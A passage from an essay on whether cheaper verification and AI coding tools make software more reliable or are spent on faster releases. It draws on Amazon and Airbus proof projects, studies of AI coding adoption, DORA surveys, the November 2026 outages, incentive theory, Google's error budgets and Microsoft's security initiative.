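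The new engine went live in early 2024, after four years of work, without incident. It makes decisions about three times as fast, and the average delay fell by 65% across Amazon's services. During its trial, the team noticed some slow cases, rewrote the code, proved it correct again and restarted the trial. No optimisation caused a wrong answer. Amazon also optimised its encryption code, letting one of its processors do up to 94% more work, and proved those optimisations correct.

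The team aimed to match the old engine exactly, so customers did not get more accurate decisions on launch day. The team ran both engines side by side on live requests during 2023. The final version gave the same decisions as the old one on 10^15 requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion a second. Any gain in reliability comes later, when the team makes changes that would otherwise have gone wrong.

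For a while, proof also delayed the team's releases by up to 14 days, because most changes to the code or its tools broke at least one proof, often for no obvious reason. The engineers cut the number of fragile proof steps from 41 to 4, partly by spelling out more of the reasoning. In the part of the engine that handles text, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

### Proof in place of tests on aircraft

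Aircraft makers normally have to satisfy DO-178C, a standard that lists what a developer must show about flight software and sets stricter requirements for more critical functions. Verification can cost these projects up to seven times as much as the rest of development, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013).

Under the standard, developers write requirements for the program as a whole and for its individual functions, and test the finished program against both. They also measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If a part never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no business being there. This measurement makes no sense for a proof, which doesn't run anything. In 2011 the industry therefore added a supplement, DO-333, which allows proof to replace some tests if the developer does four other things:

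- prove each requirement for all cases, and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send
- check that the requirements specify an output for every possible input
- check that each output depends only on the inputs it should
- review the code for anything that no requirement calls for

The developer must also show that what it proved about the source code still holds for the machine code on the aircraft. Some testing is still required, and in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), written while the supplement was still a draft, Brown, Delseny and colleagues say it always will be.

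Airbus had started earlier, by agreement with the certification authorities. Its engineers stopped testing individual functions in parts of the software for the A380, A350 and A400M. Instead, they wrote in mathematical notation what each function must do and had a tool prove that the code did it. This took less effort overall than testing, especially during maintenance, when the tool can repeat the proofs automatically.

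Engineers at Dassault Aviation, which makes business jets, used to spend about a person-month on each release of the company's flight-control software, justifying by hand that abnormal inputs could not disrupt it. Setting up an automated analysis takes about as long, but the team can reuse it, so Dassault saves about a person-month on each release after the first.

Airbus later set a more ambitious target, to cut the cost of design and function-level checking by 75% while maintaining safety. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) describe a new process meant to achieve this. They had not reached the target and had no firm measurements from the first two projects, but were confident of a 50% gain in productivity. If that means 50% more work for the same money, the cost of the same work falls by only a third.

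Reducing faults was not among the goals, and there may have been few left to remove. According to Moy and colleagues, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements between 1992, when the previous version of the standard came out, and 2013. They add that errors in working systems tend to be in the requirements, which a proof assumes are correct. When better checking can prevent hardly any failures, the possible safety gain is close to zero, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it the firm used up.

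Bernardi and colleagues report that Airbus cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12% by using CompCert, a proved compiler, which leaves more spare time on a flight computer. Developers of critical flight software usually have to trace the machine code back to the source, so they choose compiler settings that keep the two similar. With a proved compiler, Airbus can skip the tracing and let the compiler optimise the code.

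### Who sets the standard

Amazon spent extra to add proofs to its existing reviews and tests. Its software had fewer design faults and ran faster, and Amazon could change it more freely. Airbus had to meet the same assurance objectives with or without proof, so most of its gain was lower cost.

An outside standard of this kind stops a firm from weakening its checks when they become cheaper, but it doesn't reward the firm for exceeding its requirements. With cheaper checks, a maker of flight software can meet the same objectives for less money, and passengers will be about as safe as they were.

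The aviation standard DO-178C sets the evidence a developer must provide for the software it writes, but doesn't limit how much it writes. Airbus's software has grown exponentially over four decades as functions moved from hardware into code, and Brahmi and colleagues give this growth as the reason for cutting the cost of checking. If cheaper checking makes it affordable to double the software again, an aircraft could carry twice as many faults even though all its code meets the standard. That may not matter much for flight controls, which have so few serious faults to begin with.

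The standard explains only part of the difference between the two firms. An online service can profit from changing every day and an airliner can't, so Airbus would probably have used less of its gain than Amazon did to speed up releases, even if it had written its own rules. Amazon has its own strong reasons to be careful, because a mistake in its permission engine could expose customers' private data.

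### Why ordinary firms may do something else

Most of these accounts come from people who did the work or worked alongside those who did. Engineers are more likely to write a paper about a proof project that saved money than about one that collapsed. Formal methods were also rare in industry. In *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods*, Lecomte and colleagues (2020) call industrial uses exceptions to the rule. One of the usual explanations they list is that the market doesn't explicitly require formal methods.

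Amazon chose a program very well suited to proof. The new engine has only 2,751 lines of working code, apart from the specification and proofs, and 38 people signed the paper about it. It is used a billion times a second, so even four years of work by a large team costs very little per use. The same effort would not be worthwhile for a firm's holiday-booking system. AI can reduce the effort, but an ordinary firm's software runs far less often, so the firm would have less reason to use the savings to make its code faster.

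Both firms also had an unusually good way of finding out what their software should do. Airbus already had detailed requirements for every function, because the standard demands them. Amazon could compare its specification with an engine that customers had relied on for years. A company that sends 100,000 invoices a month would need about 800 million years to make as many comparisons as Amazon did. It doesn't need that many, but with only a few million it could easily miss a rare case.

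Even after the proofs were complete, running the two engines side by side turned up seven differences, all caused by errors in the specification rather than the proofs. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, which changed the answers to some requests. A firm that skipped this testing to save money after proving its code would have shipped all seven.

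## Has software failed more or less often since developers took up AI?

By mid-2025 almost every developer used AI, so any change in how often software fails should be starting to show. The evidence leans towards more failures, but it is weak, because the best-designed studies measure the code instead of counting failures, and the failure counts come mostly from surveys and companies with products to sell.

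### Projects that took up AI, compared with similar ones

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can edit many files at once and run commands. Teams can keep standing instructions for the assistant in a file next to their code, so the date that file first appears shows roughly when a team adopted Cursor. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used these files to find 806 open-source GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025.

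They matched these projects with 1,380 others that used the same programming languages and had similar recent activity, but never visibly adopted Cursor. They compared how the two groups changed. For example, if warnings from a static analyser grew by 10% in the comparison projects and by 43% in the adopters, the estimated effect of Cursor would be a 30% rise (1.43 ÷ 1.10 = 1.30). This method removes the influence of anything that affected all projects in the same month, such as a holiday or a better version of ChatGPT.

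In their first month with Cursor, projects made 55% more commits and added three to five times as many lines of code. After two months, the gain had disappeared. Warnings and complexity (a measure of how hard code is to follow) also rose, and stayed high for the six months the researchers tracked.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that work on their own and open pull requests. Most of the projects studied adopted these agents in mid-2025. The study separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that had already used an AI editor. The table gives average effects after adoption, and an asterisk marks those within the margin of error.

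| | Cursor | Agents as the first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already had an AI editor gained little speed from agents, but their code still became more complicated. The agents may not have caused all of that increase, because complexity in those projects was already rising faster than in the comparison group two months before they adopted agents.

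More warnings don't necessarily mean worse code. When He and colleagues allowed for how much each project had grown, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. The adopters had more warnings mostly because they had more code. A team could have no more warnings per line than before, but almost a third more possible faults in total.

Complicated code also slows later work, but He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the speed gain, far more than it did. They think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Teams still worked faster in months when they continued to edit their Cursor instructions.

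None of this evidence measures failures. Google's engineers found that few of their analyser's warnings about existing code had mattered in practice, so a 30% rise in warnings could mean hardly any more bugs for users. The typical Cursor project also had only three contributors and 51 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), and may have had nobody to review the new code. A company with compulsory review and a test team might catch many more problems. Both studies end in 2025, before the current models were released.

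Newer work suggests that "AI" is too broad a category. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people in the same projects, and followed each merged change for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people.

How a team sets up its agent may also matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links instruction files for agents to a smaller loss of quality after adoption, but teams that write such files are probably more careful in other ways too. Every project in the Cursor study had an instruction file, because the researchers used those files to find the projects, and their code still got more complicated.

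### What developers say about their releases

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) covers failures more directly, using survey answers collected from nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It measures instability by the change failure rate and the share of releases that are unplanned and made because of an incident. Among people with similar jobs and workplaces, those who had adopted AI more heavily reported faster delivery and more instability.

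The result had been worse a year earlier, when each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput, DORA's measure of delivery speed, and 7.2% more instability. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, notes that AI adoption was then linked to higher throughput but was still linked to more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was unsurprising because firms are always under pressure to move faster and stability "kind of comes second".

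If a team ships more often and a larger share of its releases fail, its monthly failures rise by a larger percentage than either its releases or its failure rate. For example, a team whose monthly releases grow by 10% while its failure rate goes from 5% to 6% has 32% more failures a month.

No third survey extended the series in the first half of 2026. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating the return on AI spending, and it relies on the 2025 research for its account of instability. Its sample calculation uses assumed failure rates of 5% before a firm adopts AI and 6% after, and the increase costs the imaginary firm $344,000 in downtime, according to InfoQ (2026).

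Self-reports can be wrong. DORA cites METR's experiment in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19% while the developers believed they were 20% faster. People are probably better at remembering whether last week's release had to be undone than at estimating their own speed. But most will not know their team's exact failure rate, and someone who dislikes the new tools may remember the bad releases more vividly. Respondents also answer the survey only once, so it can't show whether failures came before or after a team took up AI, and a team with frequent failures might turn to AI for help with the repairs.

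DORA's measure of AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a problem, and how much they trust its output. A developer who uses AI all day and checks everything will therefore score lower than one who uses it just as much and believes what it says. So part of the link between adoption and instability could come from misplaced trust rather than from AI use. The economic models predict this damage when a firm overrates its checks.

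About 59% of respondents also said that AI had improved their code quality, while 10% said it had made it worse. Both answers could be right if the code is better on average but there is much more of it, or if the faults come from how changes interact. At the time, 61% of respondents never used AI as an agent working in the background, so the results mostly reflect the use of chatbots and autocomplete.

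### The practices DORA credits

DORA's main explanation is that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Its report names seven capabilities that it says increase the benefits of AI, including a clear policy on AI, good internal data, a focus on users and a good internal platform (the shared tools that teams use to build and release software). A summary of the report, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026), also lists small batches of work and strong version control, which records changes and lets a team undo them.

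Sev presents small batches and version control as protection against instability, which is plausible because AI makes it tempting to submit very large changes. But the benefits Sev lists for small batches are less friction at work and better products, neither of which measures how often software fails. Small batches can also lower the failure rate per release without preventing any failures, as in the earlier example of split changes.

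According to Sev, AI adoption improved product performance in teams with a strong focus on users and harmed it in teams without one. A team can quickly build the wrong feature, and testing won't catch that mistake.

In DORA's foreword, Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, describes a pilot at Adidas. Productivity rose 20% to 30% on teams that could change their part of the system independently and got quick feedback, but little or not at all on teams tied to the company's slow central business software. These figures don't show whether the faster teams also broke more things.

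### Company records and their mistaken owners

Records from firms' own systems don't rely on people's memories. Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering teams, publishes the most alarming set. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* compares its findings on AI's effects in two successive years.

| | 2025 findings | 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +34% |
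| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Size of pull requests | +154% | +51% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | Not measured | +243% |

Faros sells tools for spotting engineering problems, so it benefits when managers think they have some, though its numbers could still be right. If they are, the average pull request leads to about 3.4 times as many incidents as before. Pull requests are also 51% larger, which explains some of the increase. If risk grows in proportion to size, the risk per line is still a little over twice what it was.

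The effect on merged pull requests shrank from 98% to 16% in a year, while tasks per developer kept growing. AI tools did not become that much less useful, so the two sets of findings probably cover different firms or use different comparisons. That makes it unsafe to read the columns as a trend.

Some blogs attribute these figures to DORA. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) credits the rise in incidents per pull request to DORA's report on returns, although Faros lists it among its own findings. Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* credits DORA with the 21% and 98% figures, and says that DORA's 2025 report covered more than 39,000 people, about eight times the real number. A manager who sees the same figure credited to both DORA and Faros may think that a large independent survey confirms the vendor's data, when the figure comes only from the vendor.

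The J-Curve post also says that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for incidents per pull request. If incidents per pull request are 3.4 times as high but total incidents are only 1.6 times as high, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But Faros found that developers were merging more of them. Perhaps the figures describe different groups of firms, or perhaps a few firms that started with very few incidents pushed up the average of the ratios. A firm that goes from one incident to five contributes a rise of 400%.

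DX, another company that sells ways of measuring developers' work, reports milder results. Against a benchmark change failure rate of 4%, many organisations now move up or down by about three percentage points, which can take a firm to 7% or 1%. DX says AI amplified this volatility but didn't create it. An average across all firms would hide these swings, which fit DORA's idea of an amplifier better than they fit a general decline.

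### Four firms in five

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an October 2026 report in which four in five organisations said AI code had caused them outages. The same month, InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covered a survey that may be the same one. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out for Undo, which sells AI-powered tools for finding the causes of bugs. According to the survey, the bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it, a problem Undo's products are meant to solve.

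A sponsor's interest doesn't make the answers false. A larger weakness is that the headline figure counts firms with at least one outage, which is a poor measure of how often AI code fails. Suppose every firm released 200 AI-written changes and each had a 0.8% chance of causing an outage. About 80% of firms would have had at least one. The figure would be the same if each firm released 2,000 changes with a 0.08% chance each, though the AI code would then be ten times as reliable.

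The figure also needs a comparison, because nearly all the same firms would presumably say, if asked, that human-written code had caused an outage at some point.

### Spotify and Bun

Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month as its developers took up AI. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth prompted the company to review its quality and reliability controls. Spotify then changed its testing, monitoring, ability to roll back releases and how it prioritizes work, and it automated some maintenance.

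At Spotify, the volume of changes grew first and the company strengthened its controls afterwards. With twice as many changes, controls that were adequate before may need a lot of work just to keep monthly failures steady. Some of Spotify's measures, such as better monitoring and more capacity to reverse releases, shorten failures but don't reduce their number, so users could be better off even if the number of failures rose.

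In other projects, much of the checking was in place before developers began using AI. In 2026, Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code in Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. This took 11 days with one engineer supervising, according to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

A port like this suits AI unusually well. The old version shows what the right answer is for any test, much as Amazon's old permission engine did for its replacement. Tests that run the finished program from the outside work whatever language it is written in, so a team can keep using the ones it already has. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors. The 11 days therefore probably leave out a great deal of checking work done earlier, and a team with few tests is unlikely to match the result. The speed of the port doesn't show how reliable the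 new version is, because rare faults may take months of use to appear.

### The outages of November 2026

Computer failures at nine well-known organisations were in the news between 12 and 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services were down for almost 24 hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for over four hours and reported 12,462 cancelled flights, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). In the blog post *Incidents in the news* (2026), the engineer Hochstein collected what was known about each failure. The table follows that list and adds a detail about Microsoft from Woodruff's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026).

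| Organisation | Stated or reported cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A bug in a fix from July, which appeared only under a certain kind of load |
| FAA | A flooded network, possibly after the installation of a new router |
| Workday | Services at a backup site wrote to the live databases |
| Anthropic | No details |
| United Airlines | No details |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in hardware systems on its own premises |
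| National Security Agency (NSA) | A patch for security flaws in PHP |
| Apple | An internal update |
| Marriott | No details |

None of the reports blamed an attack, and officials had no evidence that the failures were connected. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. The bug behind the outage had been in live software around the world for more than three months. Like the dormant code behind Google's 2025 outage, it would have gone undetected in a staged release.

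The argument that AI has made software fail more often rests mostly on security patches. AI models now find flaws much faster, and firms are rushing to repair them before attackers find them too. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA's failure and to outages at the banks.

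Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), a fact-checking article, found that a newspaper report making the same claim relied on three anonymous sources. It rated two of the report's three claims unproven and the other misleading. Hochstein found explicit reports of patching only in the NSA's case. A few days later, however, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed the bank's glitches on real-time patching against AI threats (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is well placed to know, but his explanation also flatters the bank by presenting the glitches as a result of protecting customers.

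The NSA case is the clearest example of cheaper checking leading to a failure. The Next Web (2026), in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, reported that researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The flaws were real and needed urgent repairs, and one repair slowed the agency's internal network.

This differs from risk compensation, because the NSA didn't become bolder. Finding the flaw had become easy, but testing the repair still took a lot of work. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams lack the time to test every update fully, since attackers can exploit a known flaw quickly. Suppose our team, which makes 100 changes a month and has 5 failures, has to add 50 hurried patches, and 10% of those fail. Its failures double to 10. Judged by outages alone, better scanning would seem to have made things worse, but that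 measure leaves out every break-in that the patches prevented. Steinhauer compares this to closing a bridge to mend a crack, and expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall as firms work through their old flaws.

The cluster as a whole is poor evidence about AI in general. Three of the nine organisations gave no useful details, and several of the known causes are ordinary ones that engineers have dealt with for decades. Chance alone would also produce a week with nine or more newsworthy outages about once a year if the average were about four a week. That average is a guess, and the calculation doesn't allow for journalists looking for more failures after those at the FAA and Microsoft. Trouble signing in to a hotel website would hardly have made national news in a quieter month.

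### Writing and checking got cheaper together

Suppose that all these sources are right, and releases really do fail more often than they did before AI. Whether cheaper checking helped would still be unknown. Three things determine how many failures a team has in a month:

failures = changes × share of changes with a serious fault × share of those faults that checks miss

AI can alter all three. For example, DORA's illustrative rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% could happen even if checking improved. Before AI, 20% of changes might have had a serious fault when the developer finished writing them, and the checks might have missed a quarter of those, which gives 5%. With AI, 30% of changes might start with a serious fault, but better checks might miss only a fifth of those, which gives 6%. With the old checks, the rate would have been 7.5%.

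To find the offset, we also need to know how many changes the team would have shipped without the better checks. Say the team used to ship 100 changes a month and now ships 130, so it has 7.8 failures a month instead of 5.

| Changes the team would have shipped with the old checks | Failures with the old checks | Expected fall | Actual fall | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0% |
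| 115 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 52% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 120% |

In the first row, all the extra changes come from code being easier to write, and the team keeps the whole benefit of its better checks. In the last row, the better checks allow the team to speed up, which leads to more failures than it would have had without them. The team's records would be the same in every row, with 30% more changes and 56% more failures.

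None of the studies above separates the effect of AI checking from that of AI writing code. Cursor can write tests as well as code, so its adopters got help with both at the same time. DORA's questions don't distinguish people who use AI to write code from people who use it to review code. Demirer and colleagues found that releases grew much less than code did, but they could not say how much of the growth came from better checking.

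A large firm could test whether AI checks make software more reliable by giving every team the same coding tools, adding the new checks for a randomly chosen half, and counting the failures that reach users over a year. If managers held release schedules fixed, the firm would measure how much the checks alone reduce failures. If they let each team choose its own pace, it would measure the reduction left after any speedup in releases. The firm would need both figures to know how much reliability it had traded for speed.

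## Which management choices keep the gain in reliability?

A firm can count the changes it ships each week but not the failures its checks prevented. So unless managers decide otherwise, it will probably use better checking to ship more changes. This can happen even when everyone means well.

### Paying for what the firm can count

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their attention between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a plan to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

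Suppose a developer spends 30 hours a week writing code and 10 hours checking it, and finishes ten changes. The firm starts paying $90 for each merged change, and nobody traces failures back to their authors. An extra hour of writing now earns about $30, while an extra hour of checking earns nothing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, writing and checking take the same effort per hour, so the developer spends all 40 hours writing. Even a one-dollar bonus would have this effect. They prove that a flat salary is the firm's best contract if it can't do without the unmeasured task. A salaried worker who doesn't mind a normal week's work will divide the hours as the manager asks.

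Suppose AI then does half of the checking, which frees five hours a week. A salaried developer can spend those hours on whatever the AI tends to miss, while a developer on the bonus uses them to make one or two more changes.

Real developers are less extreme than those in the model, since most care about their work and bad releases wake some of them at night. Checking can also make writing code easier, as when a quick test saves hours of hunting for a bug, and in that case the model supports a larger bonus for output. But a firm can create much the same problem without cash bonuses if its technology chief asks engineers to double their output and looks only at the output.

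Paying for reliability as well is difficult because the number of failures one person has is mostly luck. A developer who makes 40 changes a month, each with a 5% chance of failing, should expect two failures, but in about one month in four will have either none or at least four by chance alone. In the model, the best reward gets weaker as the measure gets noisier. Charging people for failures makes more sense where failures are frequent and easy to trace, as with the Munich taxi drivers, whose accidents reportedly fell once they had to pay part of the repair costs.

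Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting what people may do when their performance is hard to measure. A software firm could forbid merging untested code. It could also give the checking to people whose pay doesn't depend on output, since in their model it is better to put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs.

### How safety margins wear away

Firms that pay no bonuses can lose the gain too. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) argues that every system runs at its capacity, and that people use any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". He calls this the law of stretched systems, and quotes a review of military equipment in the Gulf War as an example. Designers had meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify the work, but commanders used almost every advance to ask for more work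 at a faster pace.

"Law" is a strong word for this, because Woods bases it on observational studies of workplaces such as cockpits and hospitals and doesn't estimate how much of a gain disappears. Seat-belt laws and Android's use of Rust are exceptions, since people kept most of the benefit in both.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) proposes that managers press for lower costs while workers look for easier ways to do the job, and that both move the work closer to the point where accidents happen. This movement is hard to see when there are several layers of protection, because skipping one layer usually has no visible effect.

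Suppose a team's changes contain 25 serious faults a month, and that tests, human review and staged release each miss a fifth of the faults that reach them. On average, one fault escapes every five months. If reviewers come to trust the tests and approve everything unread, an average of one escapes every month. More than a third of months would still pass without an escaped fault, so the reviewers could take a while to notice the fivefold increase.

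Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different people had decided on the ship's extra equipment, truck loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking procedures. Each was trying to save money or time in their own part of the business, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces this kind of drift. Because the simulation was built from his theory, it shows that the theory is consistent but gives little evidence of how often firms behave this way.

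Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins last, because people adapt to them. He thinks safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He would rather show people where the boundary of safe work is and let them practise working near it.

### The prevention trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001) carried out more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve how they worked. The title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, quotes an engineer at a car company.

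In Repenning and Sterman's account, output depends on how long people work and how good their process is. A team that falls behind can gain time by skipping maintenance and training. Output rises immediately, but the process deteriorates months later. Managers then mistake the time gained for extra effort. Suppose they press for more output and get the equivalent of six extra hours a week from each person, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped improvement work. A manager who can't see the difference will credit all six to effort and press again. Repenning and Sterman call the result the capability trap. Firms caught in it tend to promote the people who rescue late projects, and those people then favour others like themselves.

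The trap could keep the time AI saves from improving reliability. Suppose the tools save a team 40 hours a month. If the team uses those hours to write features, users see new features that month. Suppose it instead uses them to remove the causes of failures, that every 40 hours of this work prevents one failure a month from then on, and that each failure takes 10 hours to clean up. The team then needs nine months to get back the hours it has put in. By then it has nine fewer failures a month, but a manager whose boss looks at quarterly output would have stopped the work after three months.

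The chemical company DuPont had been in this position with its maintenance. Relative to the size of its plants, it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment was running 10% to 15% less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a game, so that staff could experience in an afternoon how planned maintenance makes things worse before it makes them better. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The time between pump failures also improved faster at the plants that adopted it.

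At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. Managers who had played the game expected this and carried on. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

Plants were not randomly assigned to these programmes, and those that volunteered may have had better managers. Software also differs from pumps because a team can keep adding new code to a program. Still, one finding directly relevant to AI is that leaders in the successful cases often reinvested the time and money freed by productivity gains in further improvement. At DuPont, company-wide job cuts later removed some of the people doing this work and limited how far the programme could spread.

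### Error budgets

Google's error budget is a well-known attempt to make the boundary visible. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company's product developers mostly gain from releasing quickly, while the engineers who keep services running gain from stability. The two groups used to argue over every risky release, but now they use a number, the error budget, to decide.

A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for 43 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) also uses the 43-minute figure. The team may release new versions while any of those minutes are left. If a bad release takes the service down for 20 minutes on day 3, another for 15 minutes on day 12, and a network failure for 10 minutes on day 19, the total is 45 minutes and the team is over its error budget.

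*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) then requires the team to stop all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems, even though the network failure wasn't its fault. If the team counts over the last 30 days, the freeze ends on day 33, when the first outage drops out of the total. If it counts by calendar month, as in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, the freeze ends on day 31, and a team that exceeded its error budget on the 28th would stop releases for only a few days. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) recommend the rolling count for this reason in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*.

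Stopping releases should help, because Thurgood's policy attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. The policy also requires the team to investigate and fix the cause of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, or about nine minutes here. All three outages above would qualify.

Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up. This can make an outage look small when it affects only some customers. In Cloudflare's failure of December 2025, about 28% of traffic failed for 25 minutes. That equals 7 minutes of total failure, about a sixth of a 43-minute budget, but the affected customers used up more than half of theirs.

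Better checking doesn't automatically lead to fewer failures under an error budget. Suppose the team with 100 changes and ten failures a month loses 4.3 minutes to each failure, which uses up its whole budget. Better checks then halve the share of changes that fail.

| Target | Failure allowed in 30 days | Changes allowed if 10% fail | Changes allowed if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 100 | 200 |
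| 99.95% | 22 minutes | 50 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes | 10 | 20 |

At the old target, the team may double its changes and have as many failures as before, which offsets 100% of the gain. Google intends this, treating the target as "both a minimum and a maximum" because it thinks extra reliability wastes chances to add features. To keep the gain, managers have to raise the target when checking improves. At 99.95%, the team can keep making 100 changes a month and have five failures.

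The error budget guards against backfire even if nobody raises the target. A team that tried to ship 300 changes at the 5% failure rate would use up its 43 minutes of allowed downtime about two-thirds of the way through the month and have to stop. Google acknowledges that this works only if somebody has the authority to stop releases. It also requires that the target not be loosened, which Google allows when a team is having trouble launching features. Moving from 99.9% to 99.5% raises the monthly allowance from 43 minutes to 3.6 hours.

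When a team meets its reliability target, Google's *Implementing SLOs* bases the next step largely on whether customers are happy. If they are, and the service needs little manual work, the team can release faster or move its engineers to another service. If they are unhappy, the team should tighten the target. That makes sense where customers notice failures and complain. But a payroll program that slightly underpays people may count as available all month, and Google's own example includes a day with 40 support tickets and no error budget used.

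A firm may also set a lower reliability target because a higher one would cost more than it earns. Google calculates that a service with $1 million in revenue would gain $900 by raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99%, and should spend no more than that on the improvement. That figure includes only the firm's lost revenue, and users may lose far more from outages.

These accounts come from Google's engineers, who explain how error budgets work but don't test them against an alternative. The case that error budgets improve reliability therefore rests on the engineers' experience and reasoning. The reasoning is fairly convincing that error budgets keep reliability from getting worse, but it is weak support for the claim that they preserve gains.

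### Microsoft puts security first, twice

In 2002 Microsoft halted development of its core software platforms to work on security, under a programme called Trustworthy Computing (Thurrott, *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*). A pause is easy to enforce because any team that ships during it is obviously breaking the rule. But it is temporary, and managers face the same deadlines once it ends. Much else about Windows also changed in those years, so it would be hard to credit the pause alone with any later fall in flaws.

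Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, which began in November 2023, changed priorities without stopping development. The company expanded it in May 2024, after a US government board criticised Microsoft over a 2023 cyberattack and a second attack came to light. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) ranked security ahead of all other features and tied part of senior leaders' pay to security milestones. Top executives would review progress every week and the board every quarter. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that an independent board would check the results before Microsoft paid the bonuses. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports that every employee also has a security priority in their performance review.

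*Securing our future* (2025) puts Microsoft's effort on this at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work, though the firm would presumably have done some of it anyway.

By July 2026, Microsoft had strong sign-in protection on 99.97% of user and device pairs and had removed 1.4 million unused apps, according to its *Securing our future* (2026). It had also fixed more than 550,000 serious flaws in open-source code. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress.

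These figures all count protections and repairs rather than break-ins. A count of break-ins would be hard to interpret anyway while AI is making attackers faster. Some of the figures are still good signs, because attackers can't use an app that has been deleted. But Microsoft bases part of its leaders' pay on milestones and then reports on those same milestones. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's logic, this will draw effort towards what the milestones cover and away from everything else, including other security work.

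Security is also only part of reliability. Microsoft's day-long email outage, for instance, came from a bug in an earlier fix. Nothing suggests that the security programme caused the outage, but a bonus for security milestones gives nobody a reason to prevent outages like it.

### Rules, limits and reserved time

The evidence for the main devices is uneven:

| Device | Best evidence |
|---|---|
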